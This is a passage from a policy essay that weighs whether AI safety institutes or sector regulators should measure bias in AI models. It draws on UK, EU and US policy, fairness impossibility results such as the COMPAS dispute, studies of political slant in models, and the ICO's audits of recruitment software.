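A security institute has an obvious reason to measure weak safeguards, because attackers can exploit them. It has much less reason to measure excessive ones, since an attacker gains nothing when a filter wrongly blocks a message in African American English. That error harms ordinary users, and the harm falls under bias and freedom of speech, the two subjects that Kyle excluded. Yet the two kinds of error are hard to separate in practice. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a filter stricter in a language it classifies poorly will catch more abuse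 but also silence more of that language's speakers. Loosening the filter will do the reverse. An institute that measured only missed threats could therefore recommend a change that made the safeguard less fair, without having the data to detect the problem.

This is the best argument for a duty on safety institutes in particular. They already test safeguards, often before release, and their recommendations can shift errors from one group of people to another. Measuring both kinds of error by language and dialect would extend that work. But the duty would cover only the safeguards, so an institute could fulfil it completely and still not know whether the same model ranks women's CVs below men's.

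## The case for leaving bias to sector regulators

Defenders of the narrower agendas can accept that gap, because they expect a different body to look at the CVs. A sector regulator enforces the law in one field or on one subject, such as employment, credit, health or data protection. Britain chose this division of work before it had a safety institute. In July 2022 the UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* proposed to regulate AI "based on its use and the impact it has" in a particular context, and to leave the detail to regulators. A white paper in March 2023 set out five principles for existing regulators to apply, which the law firm Macfarlanes lists as fairness, safety, transparency, accountability and redress. In 2024 the UK government wrote that this approach had allowed regulators to create "bespoke measures" for different parts of the economy.

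Against that background, Sunak's promise that the institute would explore bias added to existing policy, and Kyle's letter of February 2025 reversed that addition. Kyle didn't describe it that way. In the letter and the statement to Parliament, he named programmes in his own department but no regulator, though his department's spokesperson did mention regulators in the comment to UKTN. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the government had not answered when asked who might now monitor bias.

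The EU code and the second International AI Safety Report also describe a division of work. The code points to other laws, and the report is meant to complement other assessments. Such a division fails if nobody does the other half, but whether regulators do that work is a separate question from whether they are the right people to do it. The case that they are has five parts: bias depends on the context of each decision, an institute's skills are scarce, other risks are severe, the problem is old, and defining fairness is political.

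### Who knows the context

Suppose a model that ranks job applicants prefers those who can work at night, and its impact ratio for women is 0.7. A hospital recruiting night nurses may be able to justify that preference, but an office that closes at six cannot. The developer sees the same ratio in both cases and cannot tell them apart. The employer knows what the job requires, and a regulator can demand that it explain the preference. Similarly, a lender knows which facts about its borrowers predict missed payments.

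In medicine, treating patients equally can be a mistake. The best advice for a man and a woman with the same symptom may differ, and when it does, a test that changes only the patient's name would count the correct answers as bias. The British policy of regulating uses of AI follows from cases like these. In a legal example from the Law Gazette, software that predicts court outcomes needs different treatment when researchers use it than when someone sells its output to the public as legal advice, even if the software is identical.

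The same reasoning lies behind the EU drafters' view, reported by Gilbert + Tobin, that the companies building applications should answer for violations of rights. The drafters named the laws they expected to address these violations: the AI Act's own rules for finished AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms), and the Digital Markets Act (which covers dominant technology companies).

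CDT answers this by examining each law in turn. The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems in listed high-risk uses, so they don't cover a product outside those uses, even if it runs on one of the most powerful models. Only public authorities and some private firms must assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which a model developer might not run. The Digital Markets Act contains no duty specific to fundamental rights.

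These are real gaps in the digital laws, but CDT leaves out older equality law. An employer that unlawfully rejects women is liable whether a manager or software screened the applicants. The drafters' argument is therefore stronger for hiring, where such law is well developed, than for a chatbot that gives worse answers to speakers of a dialect, where it is unclear which regulator would act.

The drafters also weakened their own claim about what developers can know. For the risks that developers must assess, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final code on systemic risk, requires them to test a model in conditions that match its expected use. They must consider the products they plan to build on it and those already built on similar models. A developer that can anticipate how a novice might use a model in a laboratory can also anticipate that a recruiter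 might use it to screen CVs. *Civil society's urgent warning* adds that the AI Act obliges developers to assess systemic risks whether or not someone further down the chain must also assess them. It argues that the way a developer trains and fine-tunes a model is itself a source of risks to rights.

Some critics of the drafters' priorities share their doubts about testing models in isolation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the code's first draft, that risks supported by recent evidence would get too few resources. It also warned that developers might handle those risks badly by testing the model alone and ignoring its context. Both concerns suggest dividing the work on bias. A developer can measure differences in a few foreseeable uses and pass on the results, and the deployer can then examine its own use and justify whatever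 difference remains. The context argument shows that a test of the model cannot settle whether a difference is lawful, but the test may still help the person who has to decide.

The drafters also had practical motives. The signatories quote them as wanting to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on frameworks that many companies already used. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a March 2025 workshop spoke of the need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. This suggests that context was not the only reason discrimination moved to the optional list, though it doesn't refute the argument from context.

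### What only an institute can do

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, defended its new name by describing the staff. "We've built a team of scientists focused on evaluating serious risks to the public," he said, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. Such a team is hard to assemble. In a statement accompanying the final code, the chairs of its safety chapter urged the Commission to copy the British methods: in-house headhunters, recruiting trips to California, pay well above the usual government rate and fast hiring. They said these methods had brought in experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

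The tests also require unusual access to the model. Under the code, developers are to give evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, with a suggested minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations. A company will not give that version to many outsiders, and an employment regulator has little use for it because employers buy the finished product.

Economists would call this a case of comparative advantage, in which each body should do the work where its lead over the others is greatest, even if it is better at everything. Suppose that in a month an institute team could run four weapons tests or four bias tests, while a regulator's team could run three bias tests but no weapons tests. The institute is better at both, but if it spends the month on bias, the country gets seven bias tests and no weapons tests. If it spends the month on weapons, the country gets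 three bias tests and four weapons tests.

The regulator can also order a correction or a fine when a developer's model treats women's CVs worse. The British institute can tell the developer about the problem, but, as the code's chairs point out, it has no regulation to enforce.

This arithmetic depends on the regulator running its three tests. If the regulator has no staff who can test a model, the country gets four weapons tests and no bias tests, and an institute team may do more good working on bias than on weapons. The example also assumes that each test takes a fixed amount of the institute's time, but once an institute has negotiated access to a model and connected its equipment, it may need only a few more days to run a set of name-swap tests.

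An institute can also pay others to do the work. According to Meyer, the British institute had invited grant applications on societal questions, including whether AI might reinforce social biases when used in transport or emergency services. Such grants require money and some administration, but take very little time from the scientists whom Hogarth wanted to keep on security. They also qualify his claim that the institute had focused on security "from the start". Comparative advantage is a good reason not to move weapons specialists onto bias, but a weaker one for removing bias from the institute's remit.

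### A small chance of a very large loss

Kyle told the select committee that the institute would concentrate on "the most serious risks". The EU's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) adopted a similar principle, that measures should be more stringent for "uncertain risks of severe harm" as well as for high levels of risk. On this view, a possible catastrophe should not rank below a smaller, better-documented harm just because the evidence for it is weak.

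The argument compares expected losses, meaning the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. No agreed figures exist for either, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose biased AI seriously harms 10,000 people in a country every year, and a catastrophe would harm 10 million people equally badly. The expected losses are equal if the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 0.1%. At 1%, the expected loss from the catastrophe is ten times that from bias, and at 0.01% it is a tenth.

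A minister with one more team to assign, though, needs to know how much harm the team would prevent. Suppose that it could prevent a fifth of the harm from bias, or 2,000 cases a year, because the defects are known and a developer can fix them. Suppose also that if it worked on security instead, it would lower the probability of catastrophe by only 1% of its current value, because many others already work on security and some dangers would get past any test.

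| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected number harmed | Expected number spared by the team on security | Number spared by the team on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The probability of catastrophe at which the minister should be indifferent has risen from 0.1% to 2%. If the security team could remove a tenth of the risk instead of a hundredth, it would fall to 0.2%. Two ministers who both accept the severity argument could therefore assign the team differently, and neither could show that the other was wrong, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability.

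Expected loss also leaves out whether people can recover. The final code lists damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a sign of systemic risk, and it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. A person whom software wrongly rejects for a job may win compensation or find another one, but a large enough catastrophe could leave no courts or employers to turn to. A cautious government could reasonably spend more on such risks than the table suggests.

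Critics of the narrower agendas mostly accept the method but dispute the inputs, as CDT (2024) did when it objected to "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". The AI incidents of 2026 don't provide a figure for the table either. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

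Severity is the best reason for an institute to put most of its staff on security, but it only weakly supports putting all of them there. The first few people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the hundredth person on a crowded one, so even a government that ranks catastrophe far above bias may do best by assigning a small team to bias. The argument from severity also doesn't support handing bias to regulators, since it is only a reason for the institute to work on other things.

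### Old harms and new abilities

Weak AI systems discriminated long before people worried that a model might help build a weapon. Researchers already have methods for finding such bias, and legislatures have laws against it. But the dangers of the newest models may appear with a single release, with no regulator in place to handle them. Kyle noted a clear upward trend over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. Bengio said the International AI Safety Report concentrates on risks at the frontier because of uncertainty. An institute that tests only the newest models adds little by searching for a harm that would look much the same in last year's model.

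The EU drafters also had a legal reason, because the AI Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. But critics can cite Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, which describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities and reach. It lists "model fairness" among the factors that influence these risks, and "harmful bias and discrimination" among the dangers that international bodies have identified.

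The text doesn't fully support either side. A recital guides how courts read a law but cannot replace the definition in its articles. Still, this recital shows that lawmakers had discrimination in mind when they wrote about systemic risk. In the final code, the drafters partly acknowledged this by including capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" in their list of those that may give rise to systemic risk.

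The factual claim that bias does not depend on new abilities is less secure than it sounds. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point to research in which advanced models still discriminated, but covertly. The first International AI Safety Report, in a passage that the civil society letter quotes, also mentioned new evidence of "more subtle forms of bias". A model that has learned not to insult a group may still rank its members lower, and a test designed to detect insults would not catch this.

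New abilities also give a model more decisions to make. Older software might only score a CV, but an AI agent can search for candidates, write to them, interview them and draw up the shortlist. It can treat people unequally at each of these steps, even if the underlying bias is old.

An institute that drops bias altogether assumes that it stays the same as models improve. The institute could check this at modest cost by repeating the same small set of tests on each new generation of models. If the gaps stayed constant, it would have good grounds to leave the subject to regulators and universities, who can run known tests on released models. If the gaps grew or changed form, the capability argument would become a reason to test frontier models for bias.

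### Who should define fairness

There is a mathematical reason to take seriously Kyle's point that deciding what counts as discrimination is not the institute's main work. Several reasonable definitions of fairness contradict one another, so anyone who certifies a tool as fair must choose between them.

Suppose a tool flags people who are likely to have some problem, such as failing to repay a loan. In one group of 100 people, 50 have the problem, and in another group of 100, 20 do. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who have the problem, and 80% of the people it flags have it.

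| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

A lender and a borrower can both be right about the numbers and still disagree about whether the tool is fair. The lender can call it fair because a flag means the same thing in both groups. A borrower from the first group who would have repaid can call it unfair because such borrowers are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as their counterparts in the second group.

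Small improvements to the software cannot remove the conflict. If the lender raised the second group's false-flag rate to 20% too, the tool would flag 16 people there by mistake along with the 16 true cases, and only half its flags in that group would be correct. If the lender instead cut the first group's false-flag rate to 5% and kept its flags 80% correct, the tool would find only 10 of that group's 50 true cases.

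Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of true cases found

Here p is the share of a group who are true cases, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the false positive rate is the share of the remaining people whom the tool wrongly flags. The rule gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the second. If two groups have the same precision and the same share of cases found but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

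Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program was nearly twice as likely to rate Black people as high risk as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In the data, which came from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova showed that with rates that far apart, a tool that met Northpointe's standard had to fail ProPublica's.

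Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated, so that in each group, about 30% of the people who score 30% turn out to be true cases. The average score of true cases must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who are not true cases.

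Algebra shows why the conditions conflict. In each group, let y be the average score of true cases and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, its share of true cases, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. Rearranging gives x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with x at 0 and y at 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that getting close to all three conditions requires data close to either equal p or perfect prediction, and that the result applies to scores that people assign. They declined to recommend a way of choosing between the conditions.

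The impact ratio is another standard. If the lender in the example rejects everyone the tool flags, it accepts 50% of the first group and 80% of the second. The ratio is then 0.63, well below the four-fifths threshold. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment or university admissions but hard to justify when predicting crime. The right measure therefore depends on the field, which strengthens the argument from context.

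Even the share of true cases can be disputed. Kleinberg and colleagues note that tools like COMPAS predict future arrest, and police may arrest people from one group more readily for the same conduct, so someone has to decide whether to accept the recorded rates. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and a government scientist has no mandate to define it for employers, courts and banks. Regulators at least apply definitions that a legislature has written and courts can review.

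This is the most principled argument for leaving bias to others, but it applies more to judging a tool than to measuring it. An institute could publish the full set of figures for the lender's tool without calling the tool fair or unfair, and leave the choice to the regulator. Institutes already work this way on security. They measure how much a model helps a novice with a pathogen, even though how much help is acceptable is also a political question.

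The theorems also do not account for many cases of bias. They concern predictions about groups whose true rates differ. If a model scores a CV lower after a tester changes only the name, a difference in rates between groups did not make the lower score unavoidable. The theorems also do not justify a diagnostic aid that does worse for one ethnic group on both kinds of error, missing more illness and raising more false alarms.

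Even measuring bias involves some choice, because testers must decide which groups to compare. In Britain, Parliament has largely made that choice. The Equality Act 2010 lists protected characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, and an institute could use that list instead of drawing up its own.

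## The case that fairness work itself biases AI systems

The Trump administration also treats fairness as a political question, but it says developers have already built one side's answer into their models. President Trump wrote in the 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". If that is right, a safety body that drops fairness work loses nothing and may remove a source of error.

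Officials often treat three complaints as one, although each needs different evidence. They say that models lean left on political questions, that models give false answers for the sake of diversity, and that correcting differences between groups makes decisions less accurate or unfair to someone else.

### From a research agreement to federal contracts

*Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED report reposted by EMEA Tribune, describes a new research agreement that NIST sent in March 2025 to members of the consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". This is stronger evidence of a change in research than the later renamings, because NIST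 was telling scientists what to work on. However, deleting fairness from the list of expected skills did not prohibit members from testing for bias.

Trump signed the order on "woke AI" that July. It applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, these models must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the administration told NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its guidelines on AI risk.

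Two more documents followed on 11 December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the Office of Management and Budget, told federal agencies how to apply the order. Vendors must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report violations, and agencies may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The second document, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is an order against state AI laws. In it, Trump wrote that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results".

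The procurement rules are still in force in late 2026, and Vought's memo runs until December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. In a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and gave staff standard contract language, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, was still consulting on its own clause in the summer. Its June draft kept the two principles but dropped the earlier draft's mention of DEI, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

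Federal pressure on models for other customers is less settled. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed in July 2026 to treat undisclosed ideological steering of a model as deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal with no effective date at the end of August. Colorado has replaced its law with one that takes effect in January 2027. PPC Land (2026) reports that the FTC thinks the new law raises many of the same concerns, and that no court has yet ruled on the FTC's theory that federal deception law overrides such state laws.

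### Do models lean left?

Most published tests find that AI models lean liberal. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between +19 and +39. The eighth, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its true average could be zero.

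*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examines free-form answers instead, recording which arguments a model includes, puts first and develops at length. All eight models tested leaned towards the libertarian left on each measure. The table shows the share of answers that opened with a libertarian-left argument for four of the models.

| Model | Opened with a socially libertarian argument | Opened with an economically left argument |
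|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Grok 4 | 58.3% | 52.3% |

Developers' own tests have produced more favorable results. In November 2025 Anthropic gave several models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair came from opposite political sides, and an AI grader judged whether the model had answered both with similar care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. A month earlier OpenAI had tested its models with about 500 questions and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias.

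Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did well on Anthropic's test and still leaned left in the free-form answers. These results are compatible because a model can write an equally good essay for either side on request, yet usually start with the same side's arguments when the user hasn't chosen one. An agency should decide which result matters based on whether its staff will use the model to draft arguments or to explain an issue.

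Questionnaires are even less reliable. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. They tested each model using 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but scores changed considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format. Only 18 of the statements affect the economic score, so reversing one strong answer shifts it by about 1.1 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Under the researchers' design, a model that guesses at random scores in the exact centre, so an official looking only at the score could mistake it for a neutral model.

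The direction of the slant is therefore well supported, at least for the models tested, though newer models have since overtaken most of them. The size of the slant depends heavily on the test. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people judging answers in a US context also saw a leftward slant across various models and preferred more neutral answers.

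The administration also needs to show that fairness work caused the slant, but the evidence suggests another cause. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predicted political texts in 37 languages. The models predicted texts from far-right and nationalist parties less well than those from social-democratic parties. The pattern was much the same before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to respond to requests. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the unequal treatment comes from pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and that later tuning hardly affects it.

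A model can predict a party's prose well without favoring that party's views in answers, so this doesn't settle where slanted answers come from. But if most of the slant comes from the training text, ending fairness research would leave it in place. Developers would have to correct it deliberately, as they do other kinds of bias, and someone would have to decide what the corrected answer should look like.

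### The Gemini images

Officials have a clear example to support their complaint about false output. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images that showed historical groups as racially diverse when they were not. Trump's order cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

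In this case, a measure meant to increase diversity did make a model less accurate. No particular race or sex is correct for a picture of a doctor, and a system that always draws a white man reproduces a bias in its training data. But the race and sex of the Founding Fathers are historical facts, and Google applied the same correction to both kinds of request. Testers who checked only whether the images were diverse would have missed the fault, but they would have caught it by also checking historical requests.

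The order's next example is a different failure, in which a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. Testers would find this disparate treatment with a name-swap test, provided they compared white people with everyone else and did not look only for harm to minorities. The example therefore supports extending fairness tests to every group rather than giving them up.

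These cases are old and don't show how common such errors are in current models. The FTC's proposal makes the same complaint about text. Its example, as PPC Land describes it, is a hypothetical company that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts without telling users. The FTC names no real company as having done this. It excludes ordinary mistakes and would allow a company to pursue goals other than accuracy if it disclosed them prominently.

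### What equal results can cost

The complaint about group differences rests partly on arithmetic. The lender in the earlier example accepted 50 of 100 people in one group and 80 of 100 in the other, an impact ratio of 0.63. To reach 0.8, it could accept 14 more people from the first group whom its tool had flagged. If it picked them at random, about 11 would fail to repay. Or it could reject 18 people from the second group whom the tool had cleared, about 17 of whom would have repaid. Either change would hurt someone, and the second would hurt reliable borrowers because of their group.

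The Justice Department (2026) made a constitutional version of this argument when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's original law in April 2026. This was consistent with the administration's wider retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. The department said the state violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity" or redress past discrimination. The second objection is easier to accept, since preferring applicants from one group is disparate treatment, whatever the motive.

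The first claim overstates what such laws usually require. A lender with an accurate tool and a sound business reason can justify unequal acceptance rates. Colorado's original definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, and Trump left that word out when he quoted the definition in the December order. The more realistic version of the administration's worry is that a cautious company might still adjust its results to avoid a lawsuit.

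Not every correction reduces accuracy. If a model marks down a CV because of the name on it, correcting this removes an irrelevant factor from the decision. Better training data can help the patients a diagnostic tool serves badly without hurting anyone else. Accuracy falls when a developer forces results to match across groups that differ on what the tool predicts, or when the developer overcorrects. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) provides some evidence of overcorrection, linking later training to hiring advantages for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled ones.

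### Slant is not discrimination

That hiring result also shows why political slant cannot be used as a measure of bias in decisions. Later training appears to cause the hiring preferences, but Lerner and Yvon found that it hardly changes how models treat party texts. The two studies used different methods, but they give no reason to expect that fixing one problem will fix the other.

Researchers can measure political lean and demographic bias in the same model. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses 132 political questions to test whether a model gives more liberal answers to some groups of users, and separate questions to test whether it recommends different salaries for men and women. Debevc and colleagues looked for a direct link by having models adopt various political personas and classify hate speech. The personas affected the results less than the size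 of the model and the group targeted by the speech, and the researchers found no simple link between a model's position on the political compass and bias in a task.

A model could therefore be politically centrist and still rank women's CVs below men's, so we can't predict from a low score for political slant which applicants it will reject. Deleting "AI fairness" from a research agreement is also not a way to measure a model's political slant.

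### Who defines neutrality

Kyle's objection to letting an institute decide what counts as discrimination is even stronger when applied to ideological bias. Legislatures have at least defined discrimination, but no comparable law defines a politically neutral answer. In the "woke AI" order, DEI includes both race and sex discrimination, which critics of the administration also oppose, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose a federal employee asks a model whether employers treat identical CVs differently by race. Economists have run experiments on this for decades, and an accurate summary would have to discuss racial discrimination. Officials could disagree about whether that answer is truth-seeking or DEI.

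Objections come from the free-market right as well as from civil rights groups. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI models is "really just unworkable", and that laboratories would change their speech to suit "the political requirements of the moment". The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC's proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the agency decide which outputs are accurate enough. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, says the FTC has not shown how obeying a state law against AI harms would deceive anyone.

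The administration partly avoids the argument over definitions by relying on disclosure. Under the July order, a vendor can meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by publishing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, so buyers can judge its slant for themselves. But an agency that wants to end a contract for non-compliance will still have to define "neutral".

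### Where the administration and its critics agree

Vought and Hickok both want the government to find out whether the models it uses are biased. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) calls Vought's memo "a good starting point" but mainly complains that it is too weak, because it lets vendors test their own models and requires agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning OMB that Grok broke the neutrality rule, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust-denial talking points, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok wants independent tests, a public channel for complaints and the suspension of contracts for models that fail.

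They also agree, less openly, on where to look for bias. Vought applied the principles to any language model an agency buys, "regardless of the manner in which the LLM will be deployed". The administration evidently thinks that at least one kind of bias is worth testing for in the model itself, despite the argument from context. Vought suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. This closely resembles a name-swap test, with the political side changed instead of the name.

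Vought's memo doesn't prevent government scientists from testing for both political bias and race or sex bias. It exempts agencies' work on general methods and standards for measuring AI, the sort of work NIST does. A federal tester could give a model the same request with the party changed, then with the race or sex changed, and publish both sets of differences in its responses.

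## Whether sector regulators cover the gap

To find and correct a model that ranks women's CVs too low, a regulator needs legal power over whoever caused the fault, a way to examine the model, staff who can do so, and the will to bring cases. Britain's law is broad, but its equality regulator is short of money. The US federal government has told its agencies to stop using the part of discrimination law that fits AI best. The EU has written the most detailed duties of the three but has postponed them until at least December 2027.

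### Powers and staff in Britain

At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities for AI, according to Computer Weekly, and none is dedicated to it. Two have authority over bias in most of the economy. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act 2010, which binds employers and service providers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which requires organisations to use personal data fairly. The ICO's remit extends from training a model to using it in a phone app, provided personal data are involved.

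The EHRC and the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, in February 2026 that they have most of the powers they need (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). EHRC chair Mary-Ann Stephenson said the commission can examine the data behind a system if it identifies potentially discriminatory results. William Malcolm of the ICO said new legislation would let his office compel witnesses and demand technical reports, which outside experts would write at the provider's expense. The ICO could then order tests that its own staff can't run.

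Neither regulator can keep a product off the market. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but Malcolm said his office has "no veto as such". The EHRC needs some sign of discrimination before it can examine a system's data. Rejected applicants can rarely provide one because they don't know how the software scored everyone else.

Stephenson said the commission's problem was "less about powers" than about capacity. In 2012 the government set its budget at £17.1 million, which was then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. The budget has stayed there since, apart from a small rise expected in 2026–27. Stephenson called this a 35% cut, which implies that the commission would now need about £26 million to do what it once did with £17.1 million. The commission has also taken on new duties, such as enforcing gender pay gap reporting. The government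 promised to discuss future capacity with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the commission. Ofcom, the communications regulator, employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but it can act on discriminatory content only if that content is criminal or of a kind the law lists as harmful to children.

The EHRC has helped bring at least one case about biased AI. It supported an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because the app's facial recognition failed to recognise him, a fault that affected Black faces more often. Stephenson said the driver could not have afforded to go to court without that help. The case settled in 2024, so it produced no ruling other drivers could rely on.

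Some areas have no regulator that regularly checks AI for bias. Stephenson named social security and criminal justice as less well regulated than healthcare. Her example was the tax authority's use of travel data to find people who had left the country but still claimed child benefit. In 63% of the cases, those people had not left permanently. Some may have flown out and returned through Ireland, across a land border where nobody recorded the crossing. Such an error would fall mostly on families in Northern Ireland. Ofcom's witness, Andrew Breeze, added that some AI chatbots and image generators fall outside the online safety law or only partly within it. The Equality Act still applies to public bodies and to companies that provide services, but someone has to notice the unequal results and pursue them.

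### What the ICO found in recruitment software

The strongest British evidence for leaving bias to regulators comes from the ICO's audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Between August 2023 and May 2024, its auditors examined software that finds candidates, scores CVs and assesses interviews. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) lists 296 recommendations from the audits. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and 3% in part. The auditors found faults that a test of the underlying model would have missed, such as a search function in some tools that let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics.

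Many of the companies were already testing for bias, often with the American four-fifths rule, and could show that they had changed a tool when they found a problem. But one had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on the tool being "at least better than random". Several companies didn't know their applicants' sex or ethnicity, so they guessed, usually from names. The ICO concluded that such guesses are not accurate enough for monitoring bias.

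Wrong guesses tend to make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. The two groups are the same size, and the company's software puts one in five people from each group in the wrong one. The company would then measure these rates:

- people labelled white: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% = 47%
- people labelled Black: 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 38%

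The measured ratio is 38 ÷ 47 = 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. The ICO pointed out that a company would get more accurate results from the information employers collect from new recruits for equality monitoring, but warned that reusing it this way is unlikely to comply with data protection law. A company can avoid the problem by asking applicants for the information directly and explaining why, as one of the audited companies did with an optional survey.

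The audits were a limited check on bias. The companies took part voluntarily, and the auditors mainly read documents and interviewed staff, so they learned what the companies had measured but did little measuring themselves. The ICO also excluded tools that use generative AI, including chatbots built on general-purpose models. It later followed up with the companies with the most serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards" the changes, which is weaker than confirming that the problems were fixed.

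In a second exercise, again voluntary, more than 30 employers spoke to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The main finding in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is that many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and without all the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. The ICO also told employers to improve their monitoring for bias. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), it expects them to test regularly and to ask developers about the tests the developers run.

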